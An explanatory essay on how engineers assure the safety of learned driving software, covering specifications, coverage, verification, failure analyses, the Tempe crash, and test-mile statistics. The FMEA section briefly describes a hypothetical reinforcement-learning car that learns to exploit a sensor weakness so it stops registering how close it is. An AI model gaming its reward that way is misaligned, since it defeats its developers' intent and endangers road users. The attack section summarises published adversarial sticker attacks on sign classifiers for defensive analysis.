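Salay and Czarnecki propose that before training a model, engineers should check whether they can specify the safety requirement completely. If they can, they should program it instead. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be specified completely because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian. In their view, engineers could program "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing can find an object without identifying it. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians.

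If the software detects obstacles without recognising people, the planner may not leave enough room for a pedestrian who could step off the kerb. The car may also brake for a drifting plastic bag. To avoid these problems, the software has to recognise people, a task that engineers can specify only partially.

A necessary condition is one that every pedestrian must meet, such as a maximum height. Salay and Czarnecki lower that maximum from nine feet to eight (2.4 metres), though the lower limit is only very likely to hold, since the tallest man on record measured 8 feet 11 inches. A sufficient condition is one that only pedestrians meet, such as having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. A person in a wheelchair would not meet this condition, so the detector cannot rely on it alone.

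Sufficient conditions also face what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. An engineer can write the rule about legs and arms in formal logic, but a computer that receives pixels must first find a leg, and "leg" is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". A wire-frame model of the body avoids some of this difficulty because the computer can fit it to the image. Developers still have to train part of that model from examples, but people can read the result.

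Another useful partial specification is an invariant, a change to the picture that should not change the answer. If F is the detector, I is a picture and g is the change, then

F(g(I)) = F(I)

For example, g might move everything one pixel to the right or add light snow. The rule covers an unlimited number of pictures without defining a pedestrian. Developers can use it to make new training examples and to test the finished model. But it only requires the two answers to match, so a detector that never reports anyone satisfies it. It also needs limits on how much g can change a picture, because enough snow will hide a person.

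Engineers can write fuller requirements for the data. Salay and Czarnecki borrow a software-testing method that divides possible inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three postures and two degrees of concealment give 72 combinations, and a reviewer can check that the data contain enough images of each. Dangerous combinations should appear more often in the data than they do in real driving. The reviewer should also check the labels. Radlak and colleagues suggest that missing labels, or a poor split between training and test images, may explain some of the limitations of published detectors.

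This gives an inspector something to trace, as the brake requirements did. But the 72 combinations include only the factors somebody thought of. Salay and Czarnecki admit it is less clear what to do about examples unlike any the developers know. They suggest searching for rare cases in simulation, and having the car detect unfamiliar scenes while driving so that it can fall back on an emergency action.

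A detector can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If most of the pedestrian pictures are bright, it can predict the right label from average brightness alone. Salay and Czarnecki therefore added a requirement to check why each test passed or failed. They accept as safety evidence only an explanation of what the model actually calculated, not a plausible account of how a person might justify the same answer. Such explanations depend on research into interpreting models that was unfinished at the time.

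### What coverage shows

Testers of ordinary code can measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Suppose an ABS program releases pressure if slip is high, the vehicle is moving fast enough and the sensor is healthy. Branch coverage requires one test in which the program releases the pressure and one in which it does not. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

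| Slip high | Fast enough | Sensor healthy | Release pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Full coverage does not prove that the program is right, because all four tests could pass even if the threshold for high slip were wrong. But if no test has made the program execute a certain branch, then either the tests are incomplete or the program contains code that nobody asked for.

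The code that runs a neural network offers almost no such information. It repeats the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single picture may execute nearly all of it. The model's learning is stored in its weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons, the small calculations within the network, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Other researchers adapted MC/DC in a similar way. Salay and Czarnecki listed both as possible substitutes in 2018, when there was little evidence about how well they worked.

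Neuron coverage is a weak analogue of branch coverage. A programmer writes a branch for a reason, so a tester can check whether the program did the right thing there, but training does not give each neuron a stated purpose. A test set can also activate every neuron without including any wheelchair users.

Experiments also counted against neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang, Gulzar and colleagues altered test inputs to raise neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the models towards particular answers. Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues had argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that earlier successes came from searching for inputs that fool the model, and that high coverage contributed little. A developer can still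 report neuron coverage, but an inspector cannot draw the same conclusions from a gap in it as from a gap in branch coverage.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof about a whole range of inputs. A toy detector shows how this works. It has two inputs, x and y, and reports a pedestrian if its score is above zero:

a = max(0, 2x − y)

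b = max(0, y − x)

score = a − b

If the input is x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, and each value can vary by up to 0.1, then x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and y between 0.2 and 0.4. So 2x − y is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and y − x is at most 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. This means a is at least 0.4, b is zero, and the score is at least 0.4, so the detector will report a pedestrian for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If the values can vary by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.1, and the guarantee no longer holds.

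This is harder for large networks because each "max" can be in either of two states. With 300 of them there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time, so verification tools rule out large groups together or calculate cautious bounds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks of that size, which advised aircraft how to avoid each other. Researchers have since tried such tools on much larger models. One test in the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition was whether limited changes to a picture's pixels could alter the label it gets from VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

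For a proof, the size of the network matters less than whether engineers can state the required behaviour in terms of its inputs. The aircraft networks had five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so engineers could specify how the network must respond to a distant, slow intruder. An ABS controller has similar inputs. A camera picture has many thousands of pixel values, and no formula over those values identifies the pictures that contain a pedestrian. Proofs about image models therefore usually start from one labelled picture and cover small changes to it. They can show that slight noise will not make the detector miss the person in that picture, but they cannot show that it will detect people in other pictures.

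In driving software, proof looks most useful for the planner, which receives distances and speeds from perception. The proof holds only if those distances and speeds are correct.

### When the components disappear

Both audits assumed that engineers had divided the software into components, but an end-to-end model removes that division. Salay and colleagues gave the example of a network that Bojarski and colleagues trained in 2016 to steer a car.

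ISO 26262 requires a hierarchy of components of limited size, each with a clear function, partly so that an assessor can understand a complex system piece by piece. Researchers may find parts of an end-to-end model that seem to detect lanes, but nobody designed those parts, and they may change when developers retrain the model on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues concluded that such a model has no unit level in the usual sense. They also cited work showing that it may in some cases need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed structure. They advised that the standard allow machine learning only within components. Radlak and colleagues left end-to-end models out of their proposal.

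Accidents are harder to investigate and fix when a single model does all the driving. If a car with separate stages hits a cyclist, engineers can check whether the detector missed the cyclist, the prediction was wrong, or the planner chose a bad path. They can then test the repaired stage against its own requirements, and they can add a rule about the height of pedestrians. With a single model, they know only what the sensors recorded and what the car did. To repair it, they must retrain the whole model, which may change behaviour that had already passed testing.

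Some developers have adopted end-to-end learning anyway. The British company Wayve has built its driving software on it since its founding in 2017, and Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network in version 12 of its driver-assistance software, released widely in 2024.

Supporters of the approach reply that the boundaries between components also cause failures. A detector that passes on only a box marked "pedestrian" leaves out that the person is looking at a phone and drifting towards the kerb. Small errors can also build up from one stage to the next, whereas joint training adjusts the whole system towards good driving. The older design didn't fully meet the standard's assumptions either, because its detector also lacked a complete specification.

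The last point is fair, but the boundaries still helped, because even an incompletely specified detector has an output that engineers can compare with the street. Developers can recover some of this benefit by training an end-to-end model to report the lanes, vehicles and people it has detected, as well as a path. Those reports help engineers find errors, but the model may report a cyclist correctly and still choose a path that takes no account of the cyclist. To use the reports as safety evidence, developers would have to show that the path depends on them. Salay and Czarnecki drew the same distinction between a real explanation and a plausible one.

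## Can a learned driver's failures be listed in advance?

Coverage measures and proofs check a component against what engineers have already specified, whereas a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with what could go wrong. The American military developed the method in 1949 and Ford adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). As *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes the process, analysts list the ways a part can fail, identify the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by probability and severity, and act on the worst.

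### A broken wire and a missed pedestrian

Here is one failure of an ABS wheel-speed sensor beside one failure of a pedestrian detector:

| | Wheel-speed sensor | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The signal disappears or becomes implausible | The detector reports nobody where a person is walking |
| Cause | A broken wire | Something about the person, the light, the background, or a combination of these |
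| Effect if nothing intervenes | ABS misjudges the slip and may release a brake for too long | The planner has nobody to avoid, and the car drives on |
| How the car notices | The control unit checks whether the signal is valid | It may not, because an empty street is a normal output |
| Response | ABS and traction control switch off, and an amber lamp lights | None, unless another component disagrees |

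The brake column follows the requirements that Becker and colleagues wrote for their generic brake system. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before the fault can do harm, typically within 150 to 250 milliseconds.

Becker and colleagues covered the wheel-speed sensors with only six failure modes and 20 potential faults. The list is short because many causes produce the same few symptoms. Corrosion, vibration or a stone may break the wire, but the signal disappears in each case, and the control unit can respond without identifying the cause. Basic diagnostics detect a sensor value that is out of range or stuck. More thorough ones also detect a constant offset or an oscillation.

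The detector's only symptom in this table looks like normal operation. The causes are conditions in the scene, and they can combine. The detector may cope with a dark coat or a dark hedge by day but miss a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge at dusk. Twenty such conditions, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and nobody can be sure that twenty conditions are enough. The 2018 study of the driverless protective vehicle met the same difficulty, because tracing the effects of a failure would have required a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes, which is hard to identify.

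Analysts can still write a conventional table of failures for the camera, such as a cracked lens or a broken wire, but no finite table can cover the failures of the trained model that interprets the picture.

### Do learned components fail in new ways?

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that failure analysis needs no special treatment for learned components. They accepted that these components have faults of their own, such as an unsuitable network structure, a flawed learning algorithm or a poor training set. But they wrote that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, and that an error is always an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take that form too, so the standard's existing advice on FMEA should apply.

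In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it may find a way to collect the reward that its developers never intended. For example, a car penalized for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. Salay and colleagues traced even this more unusual behaviour to a fault in the reward, which an analyst can enter in the table like any other fault.

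The argument holds for a single output. But a failure table is useful only if its rows separate failures with different effects, and "incorrect output" is too broad to do that. It would also be too broad for brakes, because a wheel-speed sensor stuck at zero and one that reads 5 per cent high both give an incorrect output but affect the ABS differently.

An error rate also leaves out timing. Suppose two detectors each miss pedestrians in 1 per cent of camera frames, at ten frames a second. The first misses at random, so its chance of missing the same person in ten given frames in a row, a full second, is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The second detects 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the other one. Only the second is likely to kill somebody, although their error rates are the same.

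Salay and Czarnecki, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later built a method on this distinction with colleagues. *The missing link* (2021) defines patterns of misperception over a whole stretch of driving, such as missing an object within 20 metres of the car in at least 30 per cent of frames. A pattern counts as hazardous only together with a situation in which it leads to a crash. For a car waiting to turn left, the pattern would be any sequence of misses long enough for the car to pull out in front of oncoming traffic.

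Outside perception, it is unclear what counts as an incorrect output. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that engineers can compare a detector's output with what is on the street, but have no such ground truth for prediction or planning. A prediction should cover the plausible futures, so leaving out a likely turn is an error even if the other driver goes straight. A plan can only be judged better or worse relative to some driving policy.

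The 2017 claim therefore holds only in a narrow form. Analysts can keep the layout of the FMEA, but they have to replace the single entry "incorrect output" with patterns of error in particular situations. Error rates also apply only when nobody is choosing the inputs, so they don't cover attacks on the system.

### ISO 21448 and the unknown unsafe scenarios

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough. ISO issued it in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the system's specification or in its performance. In examples from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, engineers might specify a detection range that is too short for the roads where the car will drive, or the detector might miss obstacles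 too often.

An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. When the software misses a pedestrian, the triggering condition includes the pedestrian and anything else that contributed, such as rain or unusual clothing. The miss may then cause hazardous behaviour, here a failure to brake, which causes harm if the pedestrian is in the car's path and nobody reacts in time.

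Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the analysis according to which features of a scene matter at each step. Analysts can first study how bad a failure to brake would be without modelling the camera. This step includes the grip of the road, which affects whether the car can stop but doesn't appear in the detector's input. Analysts can add colours and weather later, when they look for causes. The colour of an obstacle, for example, affects the camera image but not the force of a collision.

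The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers have examined the scenario, and the car copes | Developers know that the car may cause harm |
| Unknown | Nobody has examined the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has examined the scenario, and the car may cause harm |

Developers test known unsafe scenarios directly and search for unknown ones on the road and in simulation. If the risk is too high, they change the system. They keep searching after release, and what they find can lead to a recall, as it has at the robotaxi company Waymo.

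To shrink the unknown unsafe area, developers have to discover unsafe scenarios and then address them. Suppose a team finds that its detector misses people under umbrellas at night. The scenario is now known but still unsafe. The team can retrain the detector, or it can exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Either measure can make the scenario safe, but retraining may also make a previously safe scenario unsafe. Distribution shift can also enlarge the unknown unsafe area, even if the car doesn't change.

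Nobody can measure this area directly, because a list of 5,000 discovered scenarios does not show whether ten or ten million remain. The standard therefore has developers set an acceptance criterion beforehand and compare the estimated remaining risk with it. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint publication by eleven car makers and suppliers, aims for a "positive risk balance", meaning an automated car that is safer than the average human driver.

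ISO 21448 also applies to software that doesn't use machine learning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to a path planner that uses model predictive control, a method that repeatedly calculates the best path from equations for the vehicle's motion. A supplier may sell such a planner without knowing every car it will go into, so it gives the car maker a list of triggering conditions and its assumptions about how the car maker will use the planner. The two companies can also use those assumptions to derive how often each insufficiency may occur.

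### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified the woman and where it had expected her to go:

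| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
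| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It tracked her for more than four seconds without determining that she was walking across the road.

By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. Uber had also programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

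A correct prediction a little earlier might have allowed the car to stop in time. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, and the woman was nearly 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but qualified this elsewhere in its report. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

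In the terms of ISO 21448, the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions was an insufficiency, and a person walking with a bicycle where there was no crosswalk triggered it. This scenario was fairly ordinary. Four signs on the central reservation prohibited pedestrians from crossing, and a brick pattern there looked like a path. In a one-day count three months after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians along that stretch, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. An analyst could have written the row "classification changes while the software is tracking an object" without foreseeing this particular accident. The Tempe crash is therefore evidence of an incomplete analysis rather than of a failure nobody could have listed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

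The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Salay and colleagues had warned the year before the crash that ISO 26262 does not cover this hazard, because a driver may stop paying attention when nothing has malfunctioned.

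### Adapting the older analyses to trained models

A fault tree works in the opposite direction from an FMEA. Analysts start with an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The warning-lamp calculation in the previous section used this approach and assumed that the two lamps fail independently. A detector's misses in successive frames are not independent, because a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next.

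Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore build their trees from patterns of error over time. To find the dangerous behaviours, they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to what the car should do, a technique called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). If the car should brake for a stopped vehicle, the dangerous behaviours are no braking, too much braking and too little braking. They then work backwards to the mildest error that would still cause a crash.

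Take a car that travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, which its camera could first detect at 80 metres. With brakes that decelerate the car at 8 m/s², it needs

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

to stop. It has 55 metres to spare, which it covers in 2.75 seconds. If we ignore delays in the brakes, the detector can miss the vehicle for up to 2.75 seconds without a crash. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 1.5 seconds. Developers can turn this into a requirement for the detector, such as a maximum rate of misses that last longer than 1.5 seconds, and test for it. That is much closer to a brake requirement than an average error rate is.

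Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control and not as chains of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out its five steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards and the boundaries of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Find the ways in which each command, or its absence, could be unsafe.
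4. Work out why that might happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

Becker and colleagues applied STPA as well as FMEA to their brake system. STPA showed that ABS may release a brake for too long because of a faulty sensor or a late message, but also because its program repeats the last command until new data arrive. They found 159 unsafe commands and 722 factors that could cause them, including 245 that could affect the ABS function. Half of the 722 factors were outside disturbances or harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle. Even a brake analysis therefore has to look well beyond the component, though the analysts had a list of 26 types of cause to guide them.

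STPA suits a learned driver because it can identify hazards that arise without any component failing. In Tempe, the software did not issue a necessary brake command because it had classified a moving woman as a new and stationary object. *RL-STPA* reinterprets the five steps for control policies learned through reinforcement learning. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to find the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 requires.

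Analysts can also apply these methods to the training process. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares four of them for driving datasets. It recommends HAZOP and STPA for finding broad hazards early, and fault trees and FMEA for detailed checks. In an STPA, the team that chooses which pictures to collect would be a controller, and reports from the road would be its feedback. If reports of near misses never reach that team, the gap in the training set remains. However, STPA takes expertise and produces many scenarios that are difficult to rank.

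Failure tables have changed as well. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a version of FMEA that Salay and others designed for classifiers, the models that assign objects to categories. A classifier with ten categories can confuse them in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, so analysts can list every confusion, though not every cause, and judge what the car would do after each. Mistaking a pedestrian for empty road could be fatal, while mistaking one for a cyclist may matter little.

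*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a broader table, called AI-FMEA, that lists typical causes, observable signals and controls for each failure. The causes include mislabelled data, changes in the environment, attacks, and organisational weaknesses such as poor control over software changes. The signals may be the most valuable column. The brake table works because the control unit can detect a few symptoms without identifying their causes. Similarly, a developer who cannot list every scene may still be able to monitor whether images from the road are drifting away from the training data.

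Many new methods have been proposed, but the evidence for them is limited. *The missing link* and *STEAM & MoSAFE* each illustrate their methods with a case study, which shows that analysts can carry them out. A stronger test would have separate teams use different methods to list the possible failures of the same software, then compare each list with the failures that later occurred in cars running it on the road.

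### The heavy tail of surprises

Even a good analysis misses some failures, which then appear on the road. Developers commonly handle these by driving the car, recording what goes wrong and fixing it. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this cycle might never make a car safe enough.

Koopman's argument depends on how surprises are distributed. If there are ten equally common types, fixing five of them halves the number of surprises the car meets. If there are instead 100,000 equally common types, which together cause the same number of surprises per mile, fixing a hundred reduces the total by only 0.1 per cent. Each type is so rare that developers may never see it in testing, but together the remaining types cause almost as many surprises as before. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if rare events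 make up a large share of the total. If surprises on the road are like that, he concluded, a car also has to recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely.

A developer can partly check whether this applies. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new from how often old things have recurred:

chance that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all recorded surprises

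If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises, and 400 of them were each the only one of their type, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is 400/1,000, or 40 per cent. This is because a surprise picked at random from the record has a 40 per cent chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. For a sample of this size, the statistical error is a few percentage points.

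The estimate depends on several assumptions, and driving strains all of them:

- The surprises are independent and come from conditions that stay the same. If a fleet moves from Phoenix to Boston, its old record no longer applies.
- The software does not change either. A repair removes some types, and retraining may introduce others.
- The record is a fair sample. A near miss that nobody notices does not appear in it, and unusual types may be the easiest to overlook.
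- People sort the surprises into types consistently. If an analyst counts a red umbrella and a blue one as separate types, the number of types seen only once goes up.

The estimate is that 40 per cent of surprises, not of journeys, will be of a new type. If the fleet meets a surprise every 5,000 miles, it can expect a new type about every 12,500 miles. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

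Whether the tail is too heavy for the cycle of repairs to work depends largely on how well models generalise. If developers retrain a detector with pictures of people under umbrellas, it may also get better at detecting people under parasols, and a single repair then removes many types. A model trained on more varied data may also handle scenes that nobody recorded. Koopman's argument is strongest if each repair fixes only what it was meant to fix. A developer could test this by applying the Good–Turing estimate to successive versions of the software, using the same roads, mileage and definitions of a type. If both the number of surprises and the share of new types fall, the repairs are fixing more than the recorded cases.

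### Deliberate attack

Reliability methods treat failures as accidents. In the 1970s, stray radio signals disabled some anti-lock brakes by chance, and engineers could measure such signals and shield against them. An attacker, however, searches for weak points. A pattern of marks that misleads a detector might never appear on a road sign by accident, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly against every car that runs the same model.

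Researchers have shown that such patterns also work on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers to fool a research classifier, put them on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The classifier misread the sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames. In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that after it made a small alteration to a 35 mph sign, the camera in a 2016 Tesla read 85 mph and its cruise control began to speed the car up. A newer version of the camera did not make this mistake when McAfee tested it.

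Commercial systems have proved harder to attack than research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercially sold cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but most did not work across different systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

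They identified memory as a likely reason. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to suppress it during the whole approach. If an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames and the car takes 30 frames as it approaches, the chance that the car never detects the sign is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, assuming the frames are independent. The same memory helps an attacker trying to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one brief success may be enough. As with missed pedestrians, the success rate per frame is a poor guide to what the car will do.

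Engineers can list what an attacker might try to achieve, even if they cannot list every method. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) analyses known limitations of perception networks, treating each as both a safety hazard and an opportunity for attack. For example, slow processing can make a car brake too late in ordinary traffic, and an attacker can exploit it by overloading the network. If the car is already relying on the software to brake, the driver may have no time to take over. Comparing the two analyses helps engineers find defences that address both the hazard and the attack.

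For deliberate attacks, the conventional failure table breaks down in its probability column. How often an attack will happen depends on who wants to carry it out, what it costs and whether it has worked before, so years of driving without one provide little reassurance. Testers can search for misleading patterns themselves, as an attacker would. Any pattern they find is a definite fault to repair, but a search that finds none shows only that this amount of effort was not enough, and an attacker may search for longer or know a better method.

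## How much testing would prove a failure rate?

Even a good list of failures does not show how often the car will fail. The direct way to find out is to drive the car and count its failures. Simple mathematics shows that a developer can establish a moderate failure rate this way, but hardly one as low as the rate of deaths on ordinary roads.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

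(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, testers usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester whose car drives 3 million miles without a failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million miles. ISO 21448 uses the same formula to decide when a road test may stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the required distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted chance of passing a car that exceeds it. The car fails the test if it behaves hazardously even once over that distance.

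"95 per cent confidence" means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The probability that the car is below the limit is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good the car seemed before the test.

By this standard, even the American fleet study of ABS proved rather little. The tractors covered 39.8 million miles with one malfunction that weakened the brakes. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, so the record supports only a rate below about 12 such malfunctions per 100 million miles. NHTSA could accept that because it also knew how the system worked and what braking the driver still had when it failed.

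### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives the report's best-known figure, 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

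Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and for stronger claims:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Car is no worse, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Car's rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
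| Car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A car can be safe and still fail the 275-million-mile test through bad luck. If its death rate is half the human rate, it has a 22 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death. If its death rate is a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74 per cent. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one death needs 435 million miles, and a tester who allows two needs 578 million.

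The last row of the table takes this kind of bad luck into account. If H is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate, the distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of passing a car that is no better than a human driver to 5 per cent, and using 0.842 gives a car that is better an 80 per cent chance of passing. Without the second number, the required distance falls to 5 billion miles, a figure also given in the report, but the better car then passes only half the time. The difference between the two rates is squared, so small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. A car 5 per cent better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

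*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates use the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters little for the car that is 20 per cent better, because about 99 deaths would occur over 11 billion miles. But for a car that is 80 per cent better, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too few, because even a perfect record over that distance would not prove the car as safe as a human driver. An exact calculation gives 578 million miles with at most two deaths allowed. Proof would therefore take billions of miles for a car slightly better than human drivers, but could take only hundreds of millions for a much better one. Waymo's driverless cars have driven more than 100 million miles, but mostly after the service had opened to passengers.

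The required test distance also depends on how and when the human death rate is measured. Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, points out that one crash can kill several people, so testers should count fatal crashes rather than deaths. Its figures show about 9 per cent more deaths than fatal crashes, which would raise the required test distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million. Kalra and Paddock also note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

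All these numbers hold only if every mile carries the same risk, the result of one mile doesn't help predict the next, and the software stays the same. A clean record on dry motorways is weak evidence about city streets at night, so the test routes have to resemble the roads where the car will work. Ten thousand passes through the same easy junction don't count as ten thousand independent tests. After a software update, the earlier miles are a record of the old version.

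Testers can reduce the miles required by counting something more frequent than deaths. If one hazardous failure to brake in a hundred kills somebody, the acceptable rate for such failures is a hundred times the acceptable death rate, and 2.75 million miles without one are enough. But the testers then have to show that the ratio is one in a hundred. A ratio from human crashes may not apply, because software may have fewer minor collisions than people do and still make a rare fatal mistake.

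### Hand-written software has the same problem

In 1993, Butler and Finelli made this argument about computers that control aircraft and other machines on which lives depend, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If such a computer must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure must be at least 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, testers would have to run one computer for more than a million years, or 10,000 computers at once for 114 years, before they could expect to see a single failure.

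Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could reach such a rate by fixing bugs, and then predict the rate from the trend. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, they would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing.

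Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using probability theory. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. To reduce the chance of failure in the next ten hours to one in a billion, testers would again need about 10¹⁰ hours without failure.

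According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had gone from requiring 10⁻⁹ for computer-controlled flight to claiming it had met that requirement. The same slides note that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. A system can be as reliable as its makers hope even if testing could not have proved it.

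This reasoning does not depend on how developers made the software, so it applies to both an ABS controller's program and a trained model. However, each test of the ABS program provides more evidence than a test of the model.

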